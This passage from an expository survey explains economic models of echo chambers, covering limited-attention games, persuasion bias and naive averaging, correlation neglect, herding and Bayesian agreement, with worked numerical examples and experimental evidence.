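The opposite-biased source can only announce the state Alan already thinks is more likely, so he is more likely to hear from it in the first period. The message doesn't change his opinion, but it lets him stop and save the waiting cost. When *c* is above 0.0641, this saving outweighs the extra mistakes, and opposite-biased attention is best until *c* reaches 0.1112. Above that, he does better to read his own-biased source once and decide.

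The opposite source was slower in the earlier table because the alternative was to stop at 90 percent confidence. Here, using the opposite source is faster than following the own-biased source for both periods, but slower than following it for one.

Now Bob joins, and both players have a visibility of 1.5. If both follow their opposite-biased sources, Bob is reading the one source that could refute Alan's default, and by the end of the second period he has given it 3 units of attention. Bob doesn't help Alan as long as Alan keeps looking for confirmation. But if Alan switched, he could follow the own-biased source in the first period and then give Bob all his attention, which would cut his chance of a mistake under that plan from 2.0 to 1.3 percent. Switching is so attractive that following opposite-biased sources is an equilibrium for the two players only when waiting costs are between 0.1061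 and 0.1112.

Hu and colleagues conclude that opposite-biased attention is harder to sustain with two players than with one. That is right when both players are supposed to do it, but one can still do it while the other follows his own-biased source. At a waiting cost of 0.08, their formulas also support an equilibrium in which both follow the source biased toward −1, which is Bob's own-biased source and Alan's opposite-biased one, and listen to each other in the second period. Alan's expected loss would rise from 0.068 to 0.075 if he switched to his own-biased source, and Bob's would rise from 0.0722 to 0.0726 if he switched to his opposite-biased one. This equilibrium resembles one-sided attention with two players. Hu and colleagues note that such hybrids can occur but don't work them out.

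### Confirmation first, then criticism

The second player also makes a new strategy possible, which Hu and colleagues call alternating attention. Suppose Alan and Bob are each 90 percent sure of their defaults, with a bandwidth and visibility of 2. Each starts with the opposite source. Alan has a 78 percent chance of receiving proof that he is right, in which case he stops. If he hears nothing, his confidence falls to 55 percent and he continues despite the cost. He then gives 1.07 units of attention to his own-biased source and 0.93 to Bob. If he still hears nothing, he chooses his default.

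For waiting costs between 0.0116 and 0.0193, this is an equilibrium. At a cost of 0.015, Alan's expected loss is 0.0126. His loss would be 0.0135 if he read his own-biased source once and stopped, and 0.0150 if he followed that source from the start and then continued with Bob's help.

Without Bob, the plan would make no sense, because silence from one source would cancel silence from the other and leave Alan at 90 percent, where he started. He would be wrong just as often as if he read only the own-biased source for one period, and he would sometimes have incurred the waiting cost as well.

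In this equilibrium, Alan listens to Bob, who is of the other type, because Bob began with the source that Alan put off reading. A like-minded friend who followed Alan's plan would not have read that source in the first period. The example has only one player of each type, so it can't show whom Alan would choose in a larger society, but it suggests that contact across types can be useful when people investigate in stages. Hu and colleagues don't attempt a complete solution even for two players, because the number of cases grows too quickly.

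### A compromise option

Some choices have a middle option. In *Optimal Sequential Decision with Limited Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2017), for example, a juror can accept a hung jury instead of voting to convict or acquit. Such an option can lead people to read the opposite source even when reading is so burdensome that they otherwise wouldn't.

Suppose each unit of reading adds 0.15 to the loss of the voter in the first example. If he is 65 percent sure and must choose one of two candidates, he follows the own-biased source and has an expected loss of 0.259. If he can also abstain, doing so immediately gives him a loss of 0.25 whichever candidate is better. He can reduce his expected loss slightly further, to 0.249, by looking briefly for confirmation in the opposite source and abstaining if his confidence falls to 60 percent.

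### Many states and many types

Suppose next that parents can choose among three feeding methods: spoon-feeding, baby-led weaning and a mixture of the two. Any of the three may be best, and each has its own group of parents who prefer it. Each of three primary sources announces one method if that method is best and otherwise stays silent.

A parent with a strong preference for spoon-feeding ignores the source that could only confirm it and follows the other two. A parent who prefers baby-led weaning ignores the source that announces baby-led weaning. Both therefore follow the source that announces the mixed method, and either can pass its message to the other. With *M* options, a player can use *M* − 1 messages. Peers of the same type can supply all of them, while a player of another type can supply *M* − 2. In the original game *M* is 2, so the two types had no useful messages to pass to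 each other and no reason to listen.

Hu and colleagues call the outcome a quasi-echo chamber. Everyone tests the default instead of seeking to confirm it, and gives each player of the same type more attention than each player of another type. Hu and colleagues show that a player of the same type counts as if he had a visibility of (*M*−1)λ, because a moment spent on him can deliver any of *M*−1 useful messages. For a player of another type the figure is (*M*−2)λ, so he must read more before he is worth listening to.

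With three options and a visibility of 2, a peer becomes useful once he gives each relevant source 0.288 units of attention, while a player of another type must give each 0.693 units. If everyone has a bandwidth of 4 and there are two players of each type, each player gives 1.02 units to each of two sources, 0.83 to his peer and 0.28 to each of the four players of other types. Those four together receive 1.13 units, more than the peer does.

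Full echo chambers return when each player's reading falls between the two thresholds, which can happen with more peers or less bandwidth. In the example, it happens once there are six players of each type, or with two of each type if bandwidth falls below about 1.94.

Full separation requires much larger groups when there are more options. With ten options and the same bandwidth per relevant source, other types can supply eight of the nine useful messages, and full separation requires about 280 players of each type. A choice between two candidates is therefore the case most favourable to echo chambers, and the theory is less convincing for questions with many plausible answers. The result for more than two options is also weaker than the one for two, because Hu and colleagues assume strong preferences and compare only pure equilibria in which all types behave alike.

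### When messages can be false

The two-state model can also allow for errors, with each source announcing its state with probability ε when that state is false. A parent who hears from the own-biased source and knows nothing else then believes with probability 1/(1+ε) that the default is wrong. The parent switches only above 1/(1+β), so the message can change the decision only if ε is less than β.

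For example, with a 20 percent error rate, a message leaves the parent 83 percent sure that the default is wrong. At a β of 0.1, the parent needs to be 91 percent sure, so the message is useless. Strong preferences help produce echo chambers when messages are proof, but when sources are unreliable, they can leave people with no source worth listening to.

Errors also invalidate the formula for the disruption probability. The formula multiplies the chances that each route fails, which works because a single delivery by any route reveals the state. With errors, both messages may circulate at once and the same friend can pass on either, so what Alan infers from not hearing one message depends on whether he heard the other. For example, if he hears "+1" from Bob but not "−1", he learns that Bob's messages are getting through, and so that Bob probably hasn't received "−1".

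Each friend has two links to the primary sources and one to the listener, and each link may work or fail. That makes eight combinations of working and failed links per friend, and more than a billion for ten friends. But ten friends who report the same message are no more convincing than one, because any error happened at the source they share.

Hu and colleagues can still prove that, if preferences are sufficiently strong, echo chambers remain the only pure equilibrium when the error rate is below some threshold. They don't say how low that threshold is, but it depends on β, and the calculation above suggests that it falls as preferences get stronger. Their results for scarce attention and large populations still assume that messages are always true.

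Che and Mierendorff find that, for a single reader with time to wait, small errors leave the pattern of extreme and moderate readers intact as long as people act on the first message they receive. When false messages are more common, a reader may treat the first one as a reason to keep looking, and the pattern becomes much more complicated. Even small errors, however, make a late message less convincing to someone who looks for confirmation first, because he has already begun to doubt. Among people with the same starting belief, those who take longest to decide are therefore wrong more often.

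### Sources and friends with aims of their own

None of these extensions lets a source choose what to cover. The rules of the game make its two primary sources specialise. Perego and Yuksel (2022) show in *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* that competition alone can produce specialisation. Competing news firms provide less information on issues of common interest and more on issues that divide their readers. Each reader learns more about what matters to him, but disagreement grows and policy gets worse. Adding sources can therefore harm a society even if each reader chooses well among them.

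Polarised coverage isn't always harmful. In *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), two outlets compete for a voter with a fixed amount of attention by choosing how much to cover each of two issues. They may polarise without making the voter worse off, but the model doesn't let them lie or withhold facts. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) lets outlets choose both their bias and the quality of their reporting, and finds that competition for attention is enough to make them provide informative news.

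The friends in the game also have no choice about what to pass on. If they suppressed half of the messages that contradict the group's default, then at a visibility of 2 even a friend who always had the news would be no better than the primary source. Everyone would still follow the own-biased source, but nobody would listen to friends.

When friends can also lie, as in Jann and Schottmuller's model, separation can instead let people communicate more. Giovanniello (2025), in *Echo Chambers*, also finds that echo chambers form when voters communicate strategically during a campaign. Both models predict separation even when attention is plentiful.

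Finally, contacts in the game take no effort to set up. In the earlier chamber of 100, members would start dropping contacts if maintaining each one used a ten-thousandth of a unit of bandwidth. A large group would then need a sparser network, perhaps one closer to the few hubs in Galeotti and Goyal's model. This would not weaken the division between the sides, which in large chambers depends on the default rather than on who else is in the chamber.

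## Comparison with persuasion bias and other naive learning

Players in the attention game know exactly how much information a friend's message or silence carries. In an older family of models, people don't notice when they hear the same information repeatedly. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this error persuasion bias. On its own, this bias makes people agree, even though it may seem like a natural cause of echo chambers.

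### Repeated averaging on a fixed network

DeMarzo and colleagues build on a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to. The network of who listens to whom never changes.

The first round of averaging can be rational. Suppose everyone starts with an estimate of some number, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The best way to combine the estimates is then to average them, with more weight on the more precise ones. People go wrong when they keep using the same weights in later rounds, because the opinions they hear by then already incorporate one another.

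For example, Gina, Hugo and Iris live in a row and talk only to their next-door neighbours. They are guessing how many days the roadworks outside will last, and their first guesses are equally reliable. Each gives equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own:

| Listener | Weight on Gina | Weight on Hugo | Weight on Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Hugo | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
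| Iris | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If **T** is this table of weights and **p**(*t*) is the list of opinions after *t* rounds, then

**p**(*t*) = **Tp**(*t*−1) = **T**ᵗ**p**(0).

Suppose Hugo first guesses 90 days and the other two guess 20. Correct pooling gives the plain average, 43.3. Hugo hears both of the others in the first round, so he reaches 43.3 immediately and should stop there. But Gina and Iris have each moved to 55 after hearing him. In the second round he treats their new opinions as fresh evidence and moves up to 51.1, although the only change is that each opinion now includes his own first guess. The three eventually agree on 50.

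A person's influence is the weight of their first guess in the final consensus. The list of influences, **w**, adds up to 1 and satisfies **wT** = **w**, so it is the stationary distribution of **T**. The average opinion under these weights stays the same in every round, since **wp**(*t*) = **wTp**(*t*−1) = **wp**(*t*−1). Once everyone agrees, that average is the consensus, so the consensus equals the weighted average of the first guesses.

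Here Hugo's influence is 3/7 and the others' is 2/7 each, whereas correct pooling would give everyone 1/3. Hugo's share is consistent because he receives half of Gina's 2/7, a third of his own 3/7 and half of Iris's 2/7, which are 1/7 each and add up to 3/7. If Gina had guessed 90 and the other two had guessed 20, the group would have settled on 40 instead of 50, with the same evidence.

When listening is mutual and everyone weights what they hear equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of opinions they hear, including their own. If one person talks to everybody and the rest talk only to that person, the central person's first guess makes up about a third of the consensus, however large the group. Golub and Jackson (2007) prove in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* that the consensus of a growing society approaches the truth only if the largest individual influence shrinks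 to zero. A society with such a central person does not meet this condition, but many less centralized societies do, so naive people can still be collectively right.

Averaging also assumes that everyone has an initial opinion. If many people start without one, they adopt the first that reaches them, and a signal that starts close to others may be the first to reach very few people. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that the outcome may then reflect only a fraction of the available signals.

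### Disagreement that fades along one line

Golub and Jackson show that if everyone can hear everyone else, directly or through a chain of others, opinions converge to a consensus from any starting point if and only if the lengths of the loops in the network have no common divisor above 1. Two people who always adopt each other's opinion violate this condition and swap views forever. The condition holds if at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

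People's disagreement follows a regular pattern before they reach agreement. In each round, the gap between Gina and Iris halves, while Hugo's distance from the midpoint between them shrinks to a sixth of its previous size. After five rounds, the gap is 1/32 of its original size and Hugo's distance is less than 1/7,000 of its original size, so he ends up in the centre even if he began with the most extreme view.

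The same happens on any other question they discuss over the same network. Hugo will be in the middle on school funding and on vaccines, with Gina on one side and Iris on the other. DeMarzo and colleagues show that opinions on many issues line up this way on a single "left-right" spectrum, even if nothing connects the issues logically. In a larger network, people's places on the spectrum depend on the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly.

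Persuasion bias elegantly explains why people's opinions on different political issues are correlated, but differences of opinion keep shrinking in the model, so it can't explain why two groups continue to disagree.

Disagreement may still take a long time to fade. Suppose a society has two equally large camps, and everyone gives 99 percent of their weight to their own camp and 1 percent to the other. The gap between the camps' average opinions falls by 2 percent in each round, so it takes about 34 rounds to halve. If people give the other camp only 0.1 percent, halving the gap takes nearly 350 rounds. Golub and Jackson connect such slow convergence to polarisation between factions that distrust each other. An observer who saw only a few rounds might conclude that the camps would never agree.

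Averaging also does not require people to start with all the information they will ever have. In *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2015) study people who keep receiving new private signals and treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of what those neighbours know, ignoring how the beliefs arose. In a connected network, these people still learn the truth in the long run if they adopt any view that all their neighbours share.

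### What it takes to keep groups apart

For echo chambers to persist under naive learning, something has to stop the averaging from reaching everyone. The simplest case is two groups whose members listen to nobody outside their own group. Each group reaches its own consensus, and nothing brings the two together. But this assumes the echo chambers instead of explaining them, and one link in each direction between the groups would eventually produce agreement.

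Stubborn people can also keep naive learners from agreeing. Suppose four neighbours live in a row, and the two at the ends insist on 0 and 90 days. The two in between settle at 30 and 60. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) analyses a version with random meetings, in which the stubborn members might be political parties or media sources. In that version, ordinary people's opinions never settle, and they never agree.

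In a model by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, everyone keeps giving some weight to their first opinion. If Gina, Hugo and Iris start at 20, 50 and 80 and always give that opinion half the weight, they end at 30, 50 and 70.

Links can also depend on agreement. Suppose six people start at 0, 10, 20, 60, 70 and 80, and ignore anyone whose opinion differs from theirs by more than 15. The first three end at 10 and the others at 70. This model comes closest to the popular idea of an echo chamber, but the modeller assumes that people ignore those who disagree, which Hu and colleagues set out to derive.

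Finally, people may hear only a yes or a no from others, not how confident they are. For example, suppose two groups of three friends are linked by one friendship, and everyone adopts the majority answer among their friends and themselves. If one group starts with yes and the other with no, nobody ever changes, because even the two people with a friend in the other group count three answers from their own group, including their own, and only one from the other.

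### Counting the same article three times

People who neglect correlation treat opinions based on the same evidence as if each were based on separate evidence. This can push a group beyond the most extreme opinion any member started with, which averaging can never do.

For example, three friends who began undecided read the same article, which leaves each of them 60 percent sure that a new drug works. If they average their opinions, they stay at 60 percent. If each treats the other two as having independent evidence, they use Bayes's rule to multiply their odds, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5³, or about 3.4. That is a probability of 77 percent. If they compare notes again and repeat the mistake, they reach 97 percent on the evidence of a single article.

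The economists Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin study a rule of this kind, which they call Bayesian Peer Influence. Bowen and colleagues point out that the polarisation it produces is a shift of the whole society toward one shared extreme. The two sides move to opposite extremes only if they are also separate and start from different evidence.

Correlation neglect gives original sources unusual power. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models a biased newspaper that wants readers to vote for the government. Voters share its report and their private information on social media, and don't realize that many of their friends are passing on the same report.

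### Misjudging what friends leave out

In the model of Bowen and colleagues, a different error leads people to opposite extremes. People update by Bayes's rule, and everyone's first-hand news is of the same quality, but some friends are "dogmatic" and share only the news that supports one side. Everyone knows which friends are dogmatic, but people underestimate how often friends receive news, so they read too little into a friend's silence.

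Suppose a friend receives news 95 percent of the time, the news is right 70 percent of the time, and the friend shares it only when it favours claim A. The friend is then silent 33.5 percent of the time if A is true and 71.5 percent of the time if A is false. Someone who starts undecided and understands this will become 68 percent sure that A is false when the friend is silent. Someone who thinks the friend receives news half as often will become only 56 percent sure. This second person gives full weight to the friend's messages in favour of A but too little to the silences, which are evidence against A.

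People who correct for the selection in what one-sided friends share learn the truth with enough news, and the selection doesn't shift their average belief. If people don't make this correction, those whose friends lean one way can become certain of a falsehood while others become certain of the truth. More news makes this worse because the same small mistake accumulates.

Even minor misperceptions can polarise people, as the paper emphasises, but only if their information is poor. In the main simulation, people underestimate by a tenth how often their friends receive news, and each has 16 impartial friends, 24 dogmatic friends on one side and 16 on the other. By the model's formulas, those whose friends lean the wrong way are misled in the long run only if first-hand news is right less than about 50.7 percent of the time. With 20 dogmatic friends all on one side, two impartial friends and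 an underestimate of one half, the limit rises to about 71 percent. Serious polarisation from reasonably good news therefore requires a large misperception and a very one-sided set of friends.

Bowen and colleagues apply the model to American opinion on global warming. In 1997, 46 percent of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2021, 82 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans said so. The model can reproduce this divergence, and its acceleration around 2011, if people's circles of friends expanded then. But the size and balance of those circles, the error and the quality of the news are all adjustable, so the fit shows only that the mechanism could have produced the divergence.

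### How the attention game differs

In models of averaging and selective sharing, someone other than the listener decides who hears whom. In the model by Hu and colleagues, players make that choice themselves, and their choices produce the closed groups that an averaging model has to assume. The two kinds of theory can therefore be combined, with limited attention explaining why the groups form and naive learning describing how members then influence one another's opinions.

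Because the message is proof, a player who has heard it once becomes no more certain by hearing it from ten friends. Extra routes matter only before a player has heard the message, because they lower the chance of missing it altogether. Hugo, in contrast, revises his opinion every time it comes back to him.

Players would be more likely to double count silence if they could go on talking. In the earlier chamber of two with a bandwidth and visibility of 2, Carol and Dan are each 89.6 percent sure of the default if neither has heard anything. If they then compare notes, they learn that neither caught a message directly from the experiment, which had a probability of only 5.8 percent if the default was wrong. They should therefore become 94.5 percent sure. But each person's confidence already takes some account of the other's silence, so if they treat their opinions as independent and multiply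 the odds, they will become 98.7 percent sure. Naive people in an echo chamber would therefore be overconfident, a harm that the game leaves out.

Influence also arises differently in the two models. Hugo is influential because he lives in the middle, and would be just as influential if he had never thought about the roadworks. In the attention game, others listen to a player because they read the primary source and explain it well.

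Polarisation also means different things in different papers. Bowen and colleagues measure it by comparing the average beliefs that different groups should expect to hold. By this measure, the echo chambers of Hu and colleagues aren't polarised, because each side's average belief, taken over both states, stays at one half.

The remedies also differ. If people double-count, labeling each claim with its original source should help, and any lasting contact between groups will gradually reduce their differences. In the attention game, players would learn nothing new from labels, and they already have the opportunity to hear the other side but don't use it. If people misjudge what friends leave out, better information helps. Bowen and colleagues recommend news aggregators because a summary can be more reliable than the items in it. For example, if each report is right 60 percent of the time, the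 majority of three independent reports is right 65 percent of the time.

### Do people really double-count?

Golub and Jackson cite early experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv on three-person networks. Participants updated fairly well in some circumstances, but had trouble with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin.

Enke and Zimmermann, in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2013), isolated the double counting. Participants estimated a number from the equally reliable signals of four computers. In one condition, they saw the first computer's signal directly, while three intermediaries each reported the average of that signal and one of the others. Averaging these four reports gives the first computer's signal a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4. Participants could recover each hidden signal with simple arithmetic, by doubling the intermediary's report and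 subtracting the first signal, but many neglected the overlap.

In *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) tested the full model of DeMarzo and colleagues. They put 144 students in Barcelona into groups of four. Each student received a noisy private estimate of a target number, then submitted guesses for 16 rounds while seeing the guesses of certain others. Students earned more money for more accurate guesses and could see a diagram of the network throughout.

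In one task, the target was 81.4 and the average of the four private estimates was 80.4. In the unbalanced network, where some people had more listeners than others, persuasion bias predicts a consensus of 76.3 because the person with the lowest estimate had the most influence.

Corazzini, Petrovich and two colleagues had run a similar experiment on a different unbalanced network, which they described in *Influential listeners* (2012). Brandts and colleagues repeated it with 76 students in Valencia. The weights on the four private estimates, which would all be 25 percent with correct pooling, were as follows:

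| Network | Result | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Predicted by persuasion bias | 38% | 7% | 19% | 36% |
| First | Observed by Brandts and colleagues | 36% | 7% | 22% | 34% |
| Second | Predicted by persuasion bias | 42% | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Second | Observed by Corazzini and colleagues | 27% | 20% | 22% | 31% |
| Second | Observed by Brandts and colleagues | 46% | 3% | 21% | 29% |

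The results of Brandts and colleagues are very close to the predictions. They also had 20 groups use a balanced network, in which persuasion bias does no harm, and the weights in those groups did not differ significantly from 25 percent. Guesses within groups moved closer together, but no group reached complete agreement.

Corazzini and colleagues found much more equal weights, and concluded that people gain influence by listening to many others as well as by having many listeners. Giving more weight to people who listen to many others would be sensible, since they usually know more. Brandts and colleagues suggest that their task was harder and rewarded effort less reliably, so students resorted to simple averaging. If so, persuasion bias is partly a response to difficulty, and its strength will vary across settings.

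It also varies between people. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri put participants into networks of seven. Each received one private clue about which of two states was true, then guessed repeatedly while seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses. Among 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, they estimate that about 10 percent used Bayesian reasoning and the others followed the majority of what they saw. Among 350 university students in Mexico City, about half were Bayesian. Because participants saw only which state their neighbours had guessed, groups could get stuck on a wrong answer, like the two groups of three friends above.

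In a real social network, people may be better at keeping track of where information came from. In *Treasure Hunt*, Möbius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) gave students noisy clues and tracked how they spread through conversations. The clues travelled at most two steps, as in the game of Hu and colleagues. After the researchers accounted for clues lost along the way, a model in which people remember each clue's origin fitted the data better than one in which they double-count. However, political opinions are often harder to attribute to a particular person than clues in a treasure hunt.

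The mistake that Bowen and colleagues assume also has experimental support. They describe a 2020 experiment by Benjamin Enke in which many participants took the information they saw at face value, although the instructions had told them exactly how it was selected. Reminders reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, by Jin, Luca and Martin, people were too trusting when a sender withheld information, even after playing the sender themselves for many rounds.

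These results count against the assumption that players interpret silence perfectly. They provide much less evidence about why echo chambers form, because in the network studies by Brandts, Corazzini and Chandrasekhar and their colleagues, the experimenters decided who could hear whom. A closer test of the attention game would let participants with limited attention choose their own contacts, and then vary how much the contacts' information overlapped.

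## Comparison with Bayesian social learning

People in averaging models reach wrong conclusions because they misread what they hear. In models of Bayesian social learning, people draw every correct inference from one another, as players in the attention game do. They can still all make the same mistake, but they tend to converge on a shared view, or at least a shared action. A model that explains echo chambers without irrationality must therefore include something that prevents this convergence.

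### Herds

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how rational people can make the same mistake by copying one another. In their models, people choose one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B, when everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Suppose 99 of them have private tips in favour of B, but the one with a tip for A chooses first. The second person has a tip for B but sees that the first chose A. The two tips cancel out, so the second person relies on what everyone already knew and also picks A. Everyone else follows, and B stays empty although almost all the tips favoured it.

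To see how often this goes wrong, suppose instead that both restaurants are equally likely to be the better one, each tip is right 70 percent of the time, and people follow their own tip when the evidence is balanced. The first person follows their tip. The second does too, because even if their tip conflicts with the first person's, the evidence is only balanced. If both choose A, the third person knows of two tips for A and has at most one for B, so they choose A whatever their own tip says. The fourth person learns nothing from that choice, so they also choose A, as does everyone after them. If the first two people disagree, their tips cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

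Each pair of people starts a correct herd with probability 0.7², or 49 percent, and a wrong one with probability 0.3², or 9 percent. In the remaining 42 percent of cases, the process repeats with the next pair. So about 15.5 percent of herds are wrong, which is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09). The majority of 100 tips would be wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, but a herd begins after three or four people on average, and everyone after that ignores their own tip.

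Members of the herd know that it rests on two tips and is 84.5 percent likely to be right, which is better than the 70 percent they could manage alone. This knowledge also makes the herd fragile. If a newspaper critic who is right 90 percent of the time recommended B, people would go back to following their own tips.

Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that permanent mistakes depend on how strong private evidence can be. A tip that is right 70 percent of the time can never outweigh two equally reliable tips that point the other way. Economists call private beliefs "unbounded" if there is always some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to outweigh the crowd's choices. In that case, a wrong herd eventually breaks.

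### When people see only some of the others

Daron Acemoglu, Munther Dahleh, Ilan Lobel and Asuman Ozdaglar asked in 2011 what happens when people see only a few earlier choices, rather than all of them as in a herd. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021), which extends their work to more than two states and actions, summarises the answer. Learning requires "expanding observations", meaning roughly that people don't keep relying on the same few early choosers. This condition is also sufficient if private beliefs are unbounded.

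The proof relies on what economists call an improvement principle, which is that anyone can copy one person they observe and depart from that person's choice only when they have better evidence. Suppose the first person is wrong 30 percent of the time, and each later person has a 5 percent chance of finding conclusive evidence of the right answer. If everyone without such evidence copies the person just before them, the chance of a mistake shrinks by a twentieth at each step and falls to 3 percent after 45 steps. If they all copy the first person instead, the chance of a mistake stays at 28.5 percent for every later person.

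Letting people choose whom to observe doesn't necessarily prevent learning. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (2015), people can observe only a limited number of others and choose whom. When observing is free and private beliefs are unbounded, they learn the truth in every equilibrium, because the links they choose satisfy the expanding observations condition. When private beliefs are bounded, they never learn it for certain. Limited attention and free choice of contacts are therefore not enough to produce lasting echo chambers. Everyone in this model wants to match their actions to the same state, so the best-informed person is useful to everyone.

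### Why talking produces agreement

Robert Aumann's "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) contains the best-known result on rational disagreement. Suppose two people start with the same prior and then receive different information. If their current beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's belief, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then those beliefs must be equal. This is because a rational person who knows of an opposing opinion has to treat it as evidence.

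For example, suppose that in the attention game Carol and Dan prefer spoon-feeding and form a chamber of two, with a bandwidth and visibility of 2. Frank belongs to an otherwise identical chamber that prefers baby-led weaning. If neither Carol nor Frank has heard anything, Carol is 90 percent sure that spoon-feeding is better and Frank is 90 percent sure that it is worse. If they then meet and compare opinions, each realises that the other has heard nothing. The two silences are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so both move to 50 percent.

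With larger groups, agreement may take many rounds. Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv introduced a model in which people repeatedly choose an action while watching their neighbours do the same. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) proves that large groups of this kind learn the truth if observation is mutual and private evidence varies smoothly in strength, so that no particular belief occurs with positive probability. If evidence comes only in a few fixed strengths, they may not learn it.

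Agreeing on the best action is a weaker condition than agreeing on how likely that action is to be right. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) shows that a large group may agree on the wrong action even when everyone knows which action everyone else considers best, and knows that they all know it. Unbounded private beliefs rule this out, as they rule out incorrect herds.

### What keeps disagreement alive in the attention game

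Carol and Frank would agree if they talked, but neither has any reason to. As with the merged source, talking would make Carol's beliefs more accurate but would not improve her decision. Players in the game choose whom they listen to and want information only to make decisions, so the disagreement persists.

Limiting the news to one relay also helps to keep the sides apart. Players pass on messages but never report that they have heard nothing, so the exchange that brought Carol and Frank to 50 percent can't happen. The two-step game also prevents anyone from acting as a go-between. If messages could travel further, Frank might have Dan's news to offer Carol. Frank would need a reason to listen to Dan, and Dan might give him one by passing on news from Frank's side. People on both sides could then become useful to each other as brokers.

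Aumann's theorem also requires a common prior, and whether the players have one depends on how we interpret β. If β represents a preference, Carol and Frank share a prior of 50 percent, and after their conversation they agree on the facts but still feed their babies differently. If β represents a difference in their initial beliefs, they return to those beliefs instead of to 50 percent. Honest conversation is guaranteed to end in agreement only under the first interpretation.

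### If everyone could see the decisions

Players in the game also make their final decisions in private. This assumption matters a great deal, but Hu and colleagues don't analyse what would happen without it, so what follows is an inference from their model.

In an echo-chamber equilibrium, a player abandons the default only after receiving proof, so if Carol starts baby-led weaning, everyone who knows her default can tell that baby-led weaning is better. Suppose all players make a provisional decision after reading, see everyone else's without using any attention, and then make a final one. If anybody has switched, both sides learn the state. If nobody has, the absence of switching on one side offsets its absence on the other, and everyone returns to the even prior. In both cases, the two sides end up with the same beliefs.

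They may not keep reading different sources either. Watching takes no bandwidth, so all players can use all of theirs on a primary source. With two players on each side, Carol can read the test of spoon-feeding and watch Dan, who is reading it too. She chooses wrongly only if spoon-feeding is worse and both of them miss the news, so her expected loss is (β/2)exp(−4), or 0.0073 when β is 0.8. If she reads the other experiment, she can watch both players on Frank's side and plan to try baby-led weaning unless one of the three finds proof against it. Her expected loss is then ½exp(−6), or 0.0012, so she switches.

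As in the original game, the reason is that a player who crosses over has one more person to learn from. This gain was worth only 0.157 units of bandwidth when Carol had to spend attention on that person, but it is worth the person's entire bandwidth of 2 units when she can simply watch. Echo chambers are then an equilibrium only if β is at most exp(−2), or 0.135, instead of 0.855. The new limit is also the same for any number of players, so the theorem that large populations must form echo chambers no longer holds.

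However, visible decisions would not lead people to read both sides. At a β of 0.8, all players follow the same source in one resulting equilibrium, as in one-sided attention. Players with a β below 0.135 would still read only their own-biased source, though they would no longer disagree about the facts.

Real decisions vary in how visible they are. A secret ballot fits the original assumption well, since nobody can learn from a neighbour's vote before casting their own. Parents can often see how their friends feed their babies, so the parenting example is less convincing than the voting one. But visibility helps only if people see the decision in time and know what the other person would normally have done. A parent who sees a stranger spoon-feeding can't tell whether the stranger has seen proof that it works or has always done it that way.

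### Listening to people whose views are familiar

Several other models explain why rational people might listen only to a few others or to those like them. In *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, Sethi and Yildiz (2016) study people who face a new question in each period and can consult one other person about it. Everyone knows how well informed each person is on the current question, but they don't fully know each person's "perspective", the answer that person would give without any evidence. This makes opinions hard to interpret, because each one mixes evidence with the speaker's perspective.

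Someone with expertise π, meaning that the error in their evidence has a variance of 1/π, gives an opinion that is a weighted average of their perspective and their evidence. If a listener's uncertainty about that perspective has a variance of 1/*v*, the opinion tells the listener about the answer with a noise of

1/π + 1/(π²*v*).

The first term falls as the speaker becomes better informed. The second also falls as the listener comes to understand the speaker. For example, a pollster with a small sample and a well-known lean may be more useful than one with a large sample and an unknown lean.

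Suppose Nora follows two forecasters, Omar and Petra, and starts with a *v* of 0.4 for both. In the first month, Omar's expertise is 2 and Petra's is 1.5. The noise is 1.13 in Omar's opinion and 1.78 in Petra's, so Nora consults Omar. This also teaches her about his perspective, and if her own expertise is 1, her *v* for him rises to 0.65. The next month, Omar's expertise is 1.5 and Petra's is 1.7. Petra now knows more, but the noise is 1.35 for Omar and 1.45 for Petra, so Nora consults Omar again.

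Nora may eventually stop consulting Petra altogether. If expertise always lies between 1 and 2, then once Nora understands Omar almost perfectly, the noise in his opinion is never much above 1, while the noise in Petra's is at least 1.125. If the initial *v* were above 0.5, Petra's opinion at her best would be less noisy than Omar's at his worst, and Nora would keep returning to her from time to time.

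Sethi and Yildiz prove that above such a threshold everyone ends up consulting whoever is best informed in each period. Below it, people settle on small sets of experts. If initial uncertainty is neither too high nor too low, the population can split into separate groups whose members consult only one another, and any division into groups of at least two people has some chance of occurring. Even people who start out identical can split, because who becomes familiar to whom depends on who happens to be well informed early on.

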